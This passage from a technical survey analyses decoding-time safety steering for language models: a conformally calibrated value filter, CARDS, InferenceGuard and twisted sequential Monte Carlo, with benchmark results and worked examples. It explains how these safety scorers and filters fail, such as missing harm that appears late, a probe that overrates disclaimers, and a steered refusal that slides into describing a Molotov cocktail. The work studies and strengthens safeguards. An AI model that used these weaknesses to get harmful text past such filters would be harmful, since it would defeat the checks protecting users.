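The proof holds only if the predicted safety values are exact. If a probe gave 0.3 to any mention of poison, a threshold of 0.5 would block every safe warning about poison, regardless of what the formula allows. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data.

They let the base model answer held-out prompts, keep only the safe responses and record the probe's lowest score during each one. The filter would have intervened in a response exactly when this minimum is below c. For HH-RLHF they had about 860 safe responses. To limit needless interventions to α = 5% of safe responses, they would set c at the 43rd lowest minimum. The minimum of a new safe response is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks, so it falls below c with probability 43/861, just under 5%.

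The method applies *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which covers any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. That condition holds here because a higher c can only add interventions. Under mild conditions, the expected rate also lies within 2/(n + 1) of α for n calibration responses, or about 0.2 percentage points in this case, so the method uses nearly all of the allowed rate.

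Equal ranks depend on exchangeability, which means the new response could just as well have been one of the calibration responses. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this assumption. For example, it fails if users ask about different subjects from the calibration prompts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 860 responses, the true rate for a particular threshold would usually lie between 3.5% and 6.5%. The needless interventions could also cluster in one subject, such as safe answers about medicines.

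Calibration limits false alarms but not missed harm. Even a probe that produced random scores would meet the false-alarm limit, and the filter would then disturb 5% of harmful responses along with 5% of safe ones. *E-valuator* (2025) controls false alarms in the related problem of predicting whether an AI agent's run will give a correct result. It notes that no test based on the scores can beat random guessing if they have the same distribution in successful and failed runs.

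Besides detecting a harmful response, the filter also has to find a safe continuation from the prefix it already has. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead uses the same kind of threshold to raise an alarm, after which an operator can stop the reply or pass it to a stronger checker.

### Comparison with other steering rules

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with three base models (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-4-E4B) on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared it with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, which accepts or redraws text at random according to its score. All four methods used the same probe for scoring, so the comparison tests only their decision rules. As they describe it, their version of ARGS adds the token's probability to the score instead of the logarithm used in the original, which penalises rare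 tokens much less.

At a given level of safety, the filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's. They were about as helpful as the other methods' responses, or somewhat more helpful, on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but had no advantage in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, the methods differed most clearly on safe outputs, where the other methods lost helpfulness and similarity but the filter lost little of either. The methods were comparable on unsafe outputs.

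The filter's advantage in similarity comes partly from the measure, which compares each steered response with one particular response from the base model. The filter keeps that response until it reaches a token whose predicted safety is too low. Controlled Decoding samples every token anew, so it would produce a different text even at λ = 0, where it samples from the base model's distribution.

The next table shows the filter's results on HH-RLHF as α increases, which also raises the threshold. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

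| α | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Responses that needed the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

Safety improves substantially once α reaches 0.25, but at that setting the filter may disturb a quarter of the safe responses. At α = 0.05, safety does not improve, and the result on BeaverTails is similar, with 86.5% of responses harmless compared with 86% without steering.

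At α = 0.05, the filter changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF responses, so too little intervention can't fully explain this failure. Needless interventions account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so most of the other changed responses must have been going to be harmful. By this rough estimate, the filter changed about four in five of the harmful responses without making the output any safer. Presumably the new text often turned harmful too. A low threshold lets the program continue from prefixes that are still dangerous, and a harmful ending can pass if the probe overrates its safety.

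Replacing a token can also make a safe response harmful. In one published example, the base model declines a user's request for instructions on making Molotov cocktails and suggests legal alternatives. With α = 0.25, the filter rejects a word partway through the refusal, and the base model continues from the replacement with a disclaimer and a description of the device.

At α = 0.85, 68% of the HH-RLHF responses needed the fallback at least once. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 10 didn't reduce that share, so the probe probably scored nearly every likely token below the threshold. On the other two datasets, the fallback rate stayed below 10% at every setting. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high α, since it does little to preserve the base model's behaviour.

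A separate evaluation by Hen Davidov, one of the method's inventors, found similar results. Davidov published it under the account name HenDav in *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, a page for a downloadable probe on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The probe outputs the risk of harm, so its recommended threshold of 0.3 corresponds to c = 0.7. On 2,178 unseen HH-RLHF prompts, the filter reduced the unsafe rate from 46.2% to 35.9%, and an independent helpfulness score fell from 0.532 to 0.466. The calibrated threshold was a risk of about 0.8, or c = 0.2, which HenDav says "barely intervenes" and leaves the unsafe rate about the same.

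The harmlessness figures all depend on the same Llama judge that labelled the probe's training data. Einbinder and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions by hand to bring it closer to human judgments, and people agreed with it on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280 responses. Its remaining mistakes matter more after steering, because the filter favours harmful text that the judge wrongly rates harmless.

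### The noise test

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the probe's estimates at every step. The noise ranged from zero to twice the standard deviation of the estimates within a response. The filter produced harmless responses more often than Controlled Decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of three datasets and five noise levels. On PKU-SafeRLHF without noise, 93.5% of the filter's responses were harmless, compared with 79.5% for Controlled Decoding and 76% for the base model.

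These figures don't show that noise harms the filter less, because most of the filter's lead was there before the noise was added. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's rate fell to 85.0% when the noise equalled one standard deviation, while Controlled Decoding's was 82.5%. The initial lead came from a very uneven choice of strengths. The filter ran at α = 0.85, its strongest setting in the main comparison, and Controlled Decoding at λ = 0.2, its weakest. At λ = 0.2, Controlled Decoding gives a token certain to end safely only 22% more weight than an equally likely token certain to end in harm. Einbinder and colleagues chose the settings to imply similar values of c, but as in their theory, the filter applies c to every token and Controlled Decoding applies it only to the average.

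The test also covers only random scatter in the estimates, not a consistent error such as overrating disclaimers.

### How well the probe forecasts

The probe is a small three-layer network. For HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 24 sampled responses to each of 5,000 prompts; for the other datasets, they used 16 responses per prompt. Every prefix gets the label of the whole response, as in FUDGE. An extra penalty discourages sudden changes in the score from one token to the next, but the true value can change sharply at a single token, such as when a reply about voting gives the wrong closing time.

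The loss weights harmful responses by 0.7 and safe ones by 0.3 because harmful responses are rare. This weighting alone would turn a true value of 0.90 into a score of about 0.79. The average gap between the predicted and observed rates of safe endings was 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the dataset and the part of the response. A threshold of 0.5 on this probe so doesn't mean an even chance of harm, which is another reason to set c by calibration.

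The probe ranks responses well from early on. Its AUC on the three datasets was 0.952 to 0.957 in the first quarter of the response and 0.938 to 0.962 in the last. As with the streaming guards, there is no prompt-only baseline, so we can't tell how much of this early accuracy is a forecast. The scores hardly improve as the response gets longer, which is suspicious. On BeaverTails, with a cutoff of 0.5, the probe caught 53% of the harmful responses from the first quarter and only 59% from the last, when nearly all the text was available.

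HenDav found that a model's hidden states differ slightly depending on whether it is writing a text token by token or reading it all at once. A probe trained on states recorded during reading can classify responses well but still fail to steer them, so the released probe was trained on states recorded during writing.

None of these results separates responses that turn harmful early from those that turn harmful late. On HH-RLHF, the probe's AUC was 0.985 for the shortest quarter of responses and between 0.90 and 0.92 for longer ones, but even the longest had only about 2,000 characters. A long response can also turn harmful in its first sentence, so the lower AUCs don't measure how well the probe would handle a response that stays harmless until its last paragraph.

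## CARDS and InferenceGuard: choosing among longer segments

A steering program that chooses single tokens has to score text that has barely changed. In the dog example, it must compare "You could start by giving" with "You could start by talking" before the text shows whether the dog gets a chew toy or a sedative, though another ten tokens would usually make that clear. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which covers detecting harm mid-response, notes that harm often becomes apparent only after the continuation unfolds. Some methods therefore let the base model write a longer segment or block of text before they score it.

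Longer pieces also make a noisy scorer more useful. Exact values form a martingale, so the changes at successive tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If one token typically changes the value by 0.02, a block of 32 tokens typically changes it by 0.02 × √32, or about 0.11. Random errors of 0.05 in the scores would hide most differences between single tokens but far fewer between blocks.

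Each choice takes more computation, though, because the base model has to write K blocks of M tokens each, or K × M tokens in total, and the program keeps only M of them.

### Blockwise best-of-K

The simplest method of this kind is blockwise best-of-K, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed alongside token-level Controlled Decoding. The program samples K blocks of M tokens from the base model, scores the prefix with each block added, keeps the highest-scoring block and repeats. If M covers the whole response, every candidate is a finished response and the method is ordinary best-of-N with N = K.

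The best block length depends on how soon harm becomes visible. Suppose a response has four blocks and the base model finishes safely 24% of the time. In one case, each block has an independent 30% chance of containing harm (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and the harm is visible at once. In the other, the first block commits the response to a harmful ending 76% of the time, but nothing harmful appears until the last block. In both cases, the program chooses by a surface score.

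| When the harm shows | Base model | Blockwise best-of-4 | Best of 4 finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the block that causes it | 24% safe | 97% safe | 67% safe |
| Three blocks later | 24% safe | 24% safe | 67% safe |

When harm shows at once, the blockwise method fails at a block only if all four candidates are harmful, which happens 0.8% of the time. But if harm shows late, the four opening blocks look equally good, so the choice between them is a guess with a 24% chance of being safe. Exact values would raise that chance to 67%, because the program could then pick a safe opening whenever it had drawn one.

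When K equals N, blockwise best-of-K generates about as much text as best-of-N. But it can show the user the first block after M tokens, and it may need a smaller K. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long replies, blockwise best-of-K with K = 6 did about as well as best-of-N with N = 50.

They also varied the block length in their test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence from the base model. They didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-N would disappear.

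This result may come partly from how they measured the divergence. For blockwise methods they used an upper bound, log K − (K − 1)/K for each block. With K = 4 and a 128-token response, the bound totals 2.5 for blocks of 32 tokens and 10.2 for blocks of 8. Short candidates are often identical, and choosing between identical blocks changes nothing, so the bound probably overstates the divergence more for short blocks. That would make them look worse than they are.

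### How CARDS draws and accepts a segment

Blocks of a fixed length can end in the middle of a phrase. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, designed CARDS to cut the text where a unit of meaning ends. Before each token, the program computes the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(a | prefix) × log p(a | prefix)

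If H reaches a threshold, the program ends the segment just before that token. The idea is that a model is confident within a phrase and uncertain about how to start the next one. The thresholds were 3.0 for LLaMA-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.0 corresponds to an even choice among about 20 tokens, and 2.0 to an even choice among about 7. After "You could start by", the three candidates in the dog example have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their entropy is 1.03, below both thresholds, so CARDS would keep writing and never score "You could start by giving". CARDS also cuts off very long segments, for instance at 32 tokens.

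CARDS then scores the prefix and the new segment with an ordinary reward model, the kind that ARGS uses. It accepts the segment with probability

min(1, e^((r − τ) / β))

where r is the reward, τ is the current threshold and β controls the tolerance for low rewards. If it rejects the segment, it draws another from the same prefix. With β = 0.7, it always accepts a segment at or above the threshold, accepts one that falls 0.5 short 49% of the time, and accepts one that falls 2 short 6% of the time. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes a strict cutoff, like value-filtered decoding with segments in place of tokens.

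The threshold starts halfway between the reward model's score for the prompt alone and a final goal, then rises linearly to the goal as the response gets longer. For LLaMA-7B the goal was 8.5, so for a prompt that scores 2.5, the threshold would start at 5.5 and reach 7.0 halfway through. Li and colleagues start the threshold above the prompt's score because they consider early segments more important.

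The method needs fewer model calls than the alternatives. The next table shows the average computation needed for a response of up to 128 tokens on HH-RLHF with LLaMA-7B. TreeBoN searches a tree of fixed-length segments.

| Method | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 finished responses | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
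| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

In a test with Mistral-7B, ending each segment at a full stop gave slightly better text than ending it at high entropy. GPT-4's average score was 7.80 rather than 7.66, and the reward was also higher, but the base model wrote 55% more tokens. The entropy rule therefore saves computation, but its stopping points don't seem to be better than full stops.

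One of the published results doesn't fit the acceptance rule. A large β should make CARDS accept nearly everything, so its text should resemble the base model's, which had an average reward of 5.80. With β = 2 and a goal of 8.5, the average reward was only 3.50, and the number of reward-model calls tripled. The average scored segment also shrank from about 22 tokens to 10, although accepting or rejecting segments doesn't change where they end. Perhaps β also affected how the program sampled tokens. The usual setting of β = 0.7 avoids the problem.

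### Rewards on complete segments

ARGS relies on reward models whose accuracy on half-written responses is often close to guessing. Li and colleagues argue that this is mainly because of where the text is cut. To test this, they cut pairs of responses from HH-RLHF into segments and measured how often the reward model scored the preferred response higher after different numbers of segments. They compared their method with two others that use different reward scores, one based on the language model's own evaluation and one on token probabilities from a preference-trained model.

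CARDS plots the results as curves without giving numbers. Accuracy came closest to that on finished responses with entropy-based segments and an ordinary reward model. Even on finished responses, accuracy is modest. For LLaMA-7B, CARDS appears to have used the reward model released with ARGS, which picks the preferred finished reply about 75% of the time.

Li and colleagues also found that a prefix's reward correlates more strongly with the finished response's reward when the prefix ends at an entropy-based boundary. But this correlation is across responses to different prompts, so differences between the prompts alone could produce it, as in the SingProbe rollout test. The accuracy test is better evidence because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

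### Why an accurate reward need not be a value

Li and colleagues infer from these results that a prefix's reward approximates its value whenever the prefix ends at a segment boundary. They conclude that training a separate prefix scorer is unnecessary. Accuracy on complete segments is not enough to support that conclusion.

Suppose a model is writing a reply about a private individual and has just finished a paragraph on where she works. The paragraph is complete, harmless and well written, so it deserves a high reward. But its value depends on whether the next paragraphs go on to her career or to her gym, her training evenings and her walk home, and the finished paragraph doesn't show which will follow.

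Average accuracy would barely reveal this failure. Of the unsafe responses that Kavumba and colleagues examined, 91% turned harmful in the first sentence. Suppose a set of pairs has the same proportion, and a reward model is right 75% of the time when harm appears early but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it appears late. Its accuracy on the openings would be 0.91 × 75% + 0.09 × 50%, or 72.8%, which is only slightly below 75% even though the model cannot predict delayed harm.

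They also found that longer prefixes of randomly sampled responses had higher rewards on average, which is why the CARDS threshold rises. This is direct evidence against the approximation, because the averaging property means that exact values can't rise on average as the base model writes. The reward must differ from the value, at least by an amount that depends on length. The rising threshold can correct the average difference, but it can't separate harmless paragraphs that lead to harm from those that don't.

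The derivation behind CARDS uses the same shortcut as Controlled Decoding, averaging the final rewards before applying the exponential. Suppose a prefix leads to a final reward of 8 or 4 with equal probability, and β = 0.7. The average is 6, but the exact target distribution would weight the prefix as if its reward were about 7.5. Here the shortcut makes the program more cautious than the target requires.

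### CARDS on harmful prompts

Li and colleagues tested CARDS on 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 200 from SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged the responses against Meta's usage policies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Base model and prompts | No steering | Best of 20 | ARGS | CARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, AdvBench | 100% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| LLaMA-7B, SafeRLHF | 96% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
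| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 71% | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B, SafeRLHF | 85% | 88% | 90% | 82% |

CARDS does best in every row, but most attacks still succeed. With 200 prompts, the drop from 85% to 82% could easily be due to chance, while the drop from 71% to 63% is probably real.

On ordinary HH-RLHF prompts, CARDS raised Mistral's average reward from 5.05 to 12.49 according to the reward model that steered it, but only from 6.05 to 6.14 according to the LLaMA reward model. Li and colleagues warn that scores from different reward models may not be comparable because their preferences differ slightly. Still, such a large gap suggests that much of the gain was specific to the first reward model. Li and colleagues name the accuracy of reward models as the main bottleneck and mention the risk of exploiting a reward model's errors.

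The 128-token limit also leaves little chance for harm to appear late in a response. A response has only about six segments of roughly 20 tokens each, so a reply that would turn harmful in its fourth paragraph would be cut off before then.

### InferenceGuard's harm budget

CARDS compares each segment with a threshold on a single score, which mixes helpfulness and safety. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, separate the two. Their method, InferenceGuard, treats writing as a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the aim is to minimise a task cost (the reward with its sign reversed) while keeping the total safety cost within a budget d:

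minimise the expected task cost, subject to Σ γᵗ × (safety cost of token t) ≤ d

The factor γ = 0.999 gives later tokens slightly less weight. A separate cost model supplies the safety costs.

Many methods for such problems limit only the average safety cost. With a budget of 10, half the responses could then have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 20. InferenceGuard requires every response to stay within the budget, so it adds a number z to the state to track the remaining budget. In this example, z starts at 10 and falls as the text incurs costs. If z is zero or less at the end, a large penalty n replaces the task cost.

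This running record helps when harm builds up from parts that look minor separately. Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 3 to each fact that could help a stalker find the woman. Ignoring γ, the budget falls from 10 to 7, 4, 1 and then −2. A scorer applied to each paragraph alone would give 3 every time and might never flag the text. But z records only costs already incurred. If the cost model assigned no cost until the walk home made the harm clear, z would stay at 10 until then, like the output of an onset detector.

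A common alternative is a Lagrangian penalty, which adds λ times the safety cost to the task cost. A harmful response can then still score well if it is helpful enough. Ji and colleagues compared the two rules for choosing the best of 500 responses from Alpaca-7B. The Lagrangian rule gave a lower average safety cost than the budget rule (−1.27 versus 0.42) but kept fewer responses within the budget (52% versus 66%). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Lagrangian approach as an alternative to optimising a single score.

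### What "almost surely safe" means

In the theorem, "almost surely safe" means that a response's total safety cost, according to the cost model, stays within the budget with probability one. The proof starts from the assumption that the penalty n is infinite and the best policy (the best rule for choosing tokens) still has a finite expected cost. If responses over the budget had any positive probability, the expected cost would be infinite, so their probability must be zero.

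We can use the same reasoning for a finite penalty n. Suppose some policy always stays within the budget and has an expected task cost of C. The best policy under penalty n then has an expected total cost, including the penalty, of at most C. If task costs are never negative, its over-budget responses contribute at least n times their probability to that total, so their probability is at most C / n. With C = 5 and n = 1,000, it is at most 0.5%, and it approaches zero as n grows.

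The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Some policy never exceeds the budget and has a finite task cost.
- The program finds the exact best policy, not an approximation.
- For each finite n, the costs are bounded and never negative, and small changes in the model's internal state don't cause abrupt changes in the costs or in what follows.
- The cost model's judgment is what counts as harm.

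Ji and colleagues also prove that the problem can be solved using the model's internal state in place of the text. The resulting policy is optimal among those that depend on the text only through that state.

The theorem uses the lowest cost still reachable if every later choice is perfect, much like FaRMA's best-completion scores. A policy that always chose perfectly could wait until the last possible moment to avoid harm, so the proof doesn't require early warning.

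### Searching with a critic

The program that Ji and colleagues built instead trains a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that reads the base model's internal state. The base model writes five responses to each training prompt, and the critic learns to predict from every prefix whether the finished response will stay within the budget and what its task cost will be. The first prediction is a value, with the cost model as the judge. Unlike the theorem's best reachable cost, it can fall well before any harm appears.

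The program samples N blocks of 32 tokens and scores the resulting unfinished responses. If the critic gives a response more than a 50% chance of staying within the budget, the response's score is its predicted task cost. Otherwise, its score is the penalty n. The program keeps the best quarter of the candidates, continues from them and repeats the process up to a length of 128 tokens.

If every candidate fails, the program tries again from the same prefixes. At each position, it forbids the tokens that the failed blocks had there, so the base model has to write something different. After two rounds, it continues with the candidates it has, even if they all still fail.

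Under the 50% rule, all candidates above the threshold are ranked only by predicted helpfulness, so a block with a 51% chance of a safe ending is chosen over one with a 99% chance if the critic predicts it will be slightly more helpful. In the reply about the woman, the value is 0.75 after the mention of her gym and 0.30 after the mention of her training evenings. An exact critic would penalise the mention of the evenings, one paragraph before the harm, but not the mention of the gym.

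Ji and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter base models, Alpaca (not trained for safety) and Beaver-v3 (trained for safety), on PKU-SafeRLHF. The next table gives the share of responses within the budget. InferenceGuard without the critic uses the running budget and scores the partial text directly.

| Method | Alpaca | Beaver | Seconds per response, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.5% | 75.9% | 1.1 |
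| Best of 200 finished responses, budget rule | 60.1% | 97.8% | 58 |
| Beam search, N = 128, budget rule | 58.9% | 97.4% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard, N = 128 | 88.1% | 99.7% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic, N = 128 | 91.0% | 100% | 71 |

These are large gains, and the steered responses also had a higher average reward than the base models' responses. But the same cost model both steered and graded the text, and even by its scores, 9% of the steered Alpaca responses went over the budget, which is far from staying within it with probability one. For Beaver, even zero failures among 3,400 test prompts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

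Most of InferenceGuard's improvement over beam search came from parts other than the critic's forecast, which reduced the over-budget share on Alpaca from 11.9% to 9.0%. Ji and colleagues say beam search is weak because it doesn't take its earlier mistakes into account.

Forcing the model to write something different may matter a lot. Using the budget rule to choose the best of 500 finished Alpaca responses still left 34% of prompts over the budget. If the rule picks an acceptable response whenever there is one, the base model failed 500 times in a row on those prompts, so its chance of success on most of them must be below 1%. Ordinary sampling would rarely find the safe responses that the target distribution contains. Forbidding tokens finds more of them, but it also moves the text away from what the base model would normally write. For example, one of the published refusals contains the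 phrase "this type conversation" twice.

A limit on a running total may also favour short answers. Ji and colleagues found that when they steered ARGS by safety, most of its answers were very short and so stayed within the limit.

### When harm comes one segment too late

All three methods can choose again while they are writing the harmful segment. Whether this helps depends on how likely the base model is to write a safe segment from that point. After the woman's training evenings, it adds her walk home 70% of the time, so even four draws would include at least one safe continuation 76% of the time. In that case, recognising the harm is enough without a forecast.

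The harder case arises when the program has already accepted a segment that looked harmless but made later harm nearly certain. Rejecting that segment would have prevented the harm. Suppose only the last segment remains and every scorer recognises the harm once it appears. For CARDS, suppose also that harmful segments score 2 points below the threshold, safe ones always pass and β = 0.7. For InferenceGuard, suppose harm is nearly certain from every partial response it kept, and ignore the effect of forbidding tokens.

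| Chance that the base model writes a safe last segment | Blockwise best-of-16 | CARDS | InferenceGuard, 2 rounds of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 26% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 23% |

Blockwise best-of-K continues from the least bad of its 16 candidates. CARDS keeps drawing, but it has a 6% chance of accepting each harmful segment, so it usually accepts one of those before it draws a safe one. With a strict cutoff, it would eventually find a safe segment, but in the second row this would take 1,000 draws on average. InferenceGuard succeeds more often mainly because it draws more candidates.

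InferenceGuard also has some protection that the table leaves out. It keeps 32 partial responses when N = 128, and some of them may not contain the segment that caused the problem. But it ranks the responses that pass the safety check by predicted helpfulness, so if the critic misses the danger, responses with the dangerous opening can displace the others. None of the three methods replaces a segment after accepting it.

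## Twisted sequential Monte Carlo: keeping and reweighting many partial responses

InferenceGuard keeps several partial responses but ranks them by predicted helpfulness, so the ones it keeps aren't chosen to match the target distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a long-established statistical method, also extends many partial responses, or particles, in parallel. It copies promising ones and drops others at random, in proportions that bring the remaining set closer to the target. Zhao and colleagues adapted SMC to language models by training a network to predict the final score of an unfinished response. The main advantage is that the judge's score of the finished text corrects for errors in those predictions.

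### Importance weights

SMC builds on importance sampling, which draws complete responses from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. The program draws K responses from a proposal q, which can be the base model or any other model whose probabilities the program can compute. Each response y gets the weight

w(y) = p(y) × s(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of the response and s(y) is the judge's score. Dividing by q(y) compensates for how often the proposal writes y. If the proposal writes a response twice as often as the base model does, each copy counts half as much. The program then returns one of the K responses, with probability proportional to its weight.

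The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, the base model's chance of a safe response, because

Σ q(y) × w(y) = Σ p(y) × s(y) = Z

where the sums run over all responses. The only condition is that the proposal can write every safe response that the base model can write.

If the proposal is the base model and the judge's scores are 0 or 1, the weights are the labels, and the method draws K finished responses and returns a safe one. If the proposal is the target distribution, every weight equals Z and one draw is enough. Between these two cases, the method works better the more closely the proposal resembles the target.

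According to *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), the main weakness of this approach is that the weights have no effect until the text is complete. If a response goes irreversibly wrong in its second sentence, the program still writes the rest.

### Weighting unfinished responses

SMC splits the final weight into one factor per step. For this it needs a positive number ψ(prefix), called the twist, which estimates the final score still to come. The program starts K particles at the prompt, where the twist is 1, and repeats three operations:

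1. Extend each particle by drawing a next token a from the proposal q(a | prefix).
2. Give each particle the incremental weight

   w = [p(a | prefix) / q(a | prefix)] × [ψ(prefix + a) / ψ(prefix)]

3. Resample by drawing K particles from the current K, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight.

The first ratio corrects for the difference between the proposal and the base model. The second measures how much the new token changes the forecast. At the last token, the judge's score s(y) replaces ψ(prefix + a), and the program samples one finished response with probability proportional to its final weight.

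The program can multiply the weights over several steps and resample only when they become uneven, instead of after every token. One measure of how even they are is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which appears in the algorithm in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). It equals K when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.

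Which twist is best? Zhao and colleagues prove that it is the expected final score if the base model finishes the text:

ψ*(prefix) = Σ p(rest | prefix) × s(prefix + rest)

The sum runs over all possible endings. If the judge outputs 0 or 1, the sum equals the value. The twist can also be multiplied by any factor that is the same for all prefixes of a given length, because resampling depends only on the particles' relative weights.

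A worse twist makes the weights more variable but leaves the target unchanged, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains for text that must contain particular grammatical constructions. The target stays unchanged only if the twist is never zero where some completion has a nonzero final score. This condition is the soundness test for pruning from the section on FUDGE. A learned safety score can't guarantee it, so the program should never let a twist reach zero.

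### How errors in the twist cancel

Suppose the base model is the proposal. Multiplying the incremental weights along one finished response gives

ψ(y₁) × [ψ(y₁y₂) / ψ(y₁)] × … × [s(y) / ψ(y₁ … yₙ₋₁)] = s(y)

When the weights are multiplied together, every twist appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the twists cancel and only the judge's score remains. If an early twist was too high, the program made too many copies of that particle, but a later weight is too low by the same factor.

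The dog example, in which the base model opens with sentence A 80% of the time, shows how the correction works. The table compares exact values with the misleading surface scores, assuming the program uses a very large number of particles, resamples once after the first sentence and then finishes the responses.

| Twist and opening | Twist | Share after resampling | Final weight if safe | Final share |
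|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values, A | 0.60 | 71.6% | 1.67 | 71.6% |
| Exact values, B | 0.95 | 28.4% | 1.05 | 28.4% |
| Surface scores, A | 0.95 | 86.4% | 1.05 | 71.6% |
| Surface scores, B | 0.60 | 13.6% | 1.67 | 28.4% |

The surface scores make A too common after the first sentence, but A's safe endings then get a lower final weight than B's, which brings the shares back to the target's 71.6% and 28.4%. FUDGE has no such correction, so if its classifier is wrong about A, the error stays in the output.

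The division by the previous twist is essential. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) found that an earlier published algorithm omits this division, and showed that the algorithm's results stay biased even with infinitely many particles. In the dog example, using s(y) alone as the final weight would count the risk after A twice, and A's share would fall to 61.5% even with exact values.

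SMC also estimates Z, by multiplying together the average weights from all the steps. This estimate is unbiased for any number of particles and any twists that meet the condition above. Zhao and colleagues prove it by treating a whole run, including every resampling choice, as one draw in a larger importance-sampling problem. We can also work backwards from the last token, again with the base model as the proposal:

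- A particle whose prefix has value V and twist ψ has an expected final weight of V / ψ.
- Resampling picks a particle with probability w / Σw, and the estimate of Z includes the average weight Σw / K. The two sums cancel, so each particle contributes w × V / ψ, divided by K.
- The particle's weight w was ψ / ψ′, where ψ′ is the twist one token earlier. This cancels ψ and leaves V / ψ′.
- By the averaging property, V averages to V′, the value one token earlier. The contribution is therefore V′ / ψ′, the same expression one step back.

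Repeating the argument back to the prompt, where the twist is 1, leaves the value of the prompt, which is Z.

### Few particles

As with complete draws, the returned response is a biased sample from the target when there are few particles. With two particles in the dog example, about one run in eight or nine ends with two harmful responses. All the final weights are then zero, and the program has to refuse or start again. Among the other runs, 71.7% return a response that opens with A if the twists are exact, close to the target's 71.6%. With surface scores the figure is 77.3%, because copies of A often replace B before the final weights are applied, and those weights can only correct the shares of the particles that remain.

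An unbiased estimate can also be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the base model answers a hostile prompt safely once in 1,000 attempts, and we estimate that rate as the fraction of 100 complete responses labeled safe. The estimate is zero in 90% of runs and at least 0.01 in the rest, which is at least ten times too high. These errors balance over many runs, but any single run gives a poor estimate.

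Resampling helps when the twist provides useful information before the response is finished. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* describes it as using any early signal in the weights to shift computation towards promising text. Suppose a safe reply needs four particular sentences in a row, the base model writes each of them one time in ten, and the twist detects a wrong sentence at once. Sampling a whole reply from the base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With 50 particles and resampling after each sentence, the program succeeds about 98% of the time, using roughly as much computation as writing 50 replies.

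If the twist can't distinguish right sentences from wrong ones until the reply is complete, all the weights stay equal until the judge scores the endings. SMC then does no better than drawing 50 complete replies. This happens when the harm is delayed and the surface score stays high throughout.

Even so, keeping several particles is safer than choosing one early. In the previous section's four-block example with late harm, blockwise best-of-4 with a surface score ended safely 24% of the time. Four particles that resample only when their weights are uneven would keep all four openings until the judge scores the endings, so at least one would be safe 67% of the time. A twist that gives the dangerous openings more weight would do worse, because it could drop the safe ones before the end.

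### Using the twist to choose tokens

If the base model proposes the tokens, the program spends much of its time extending text that it will soon drop. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use the twist in the proposal:

q(a | prefix) ∝ p(a | prefix) × ψ(prefix + a)

This is FUDGE's rule for choosing tokens. For given twists, it minimises the variance of the weights at that step. The incremental weight becomes

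w = Σ p(a | prefix) × ψ(prefix + a) / ψ(prefix)

where the sum runs over all next tokens, so the weight no longer depends on which token the program draws.

If the twists obey the averaging property, w is 1. Otherwise, w measures how far the estimate at the prefix differs from the average estimate one token later, which is the Bellman error expressed as a ratio. In the FUDGE example, the three continuations of "You could start by" had an average estimate of 0.645. If the twist for the prefix was 0.80, w is 0.645/0.80, or about 0.81, and the particle loses about a fifth of its weight because the earlier estimate was too high. FUDGE would compute the same three products but ignore this difference.

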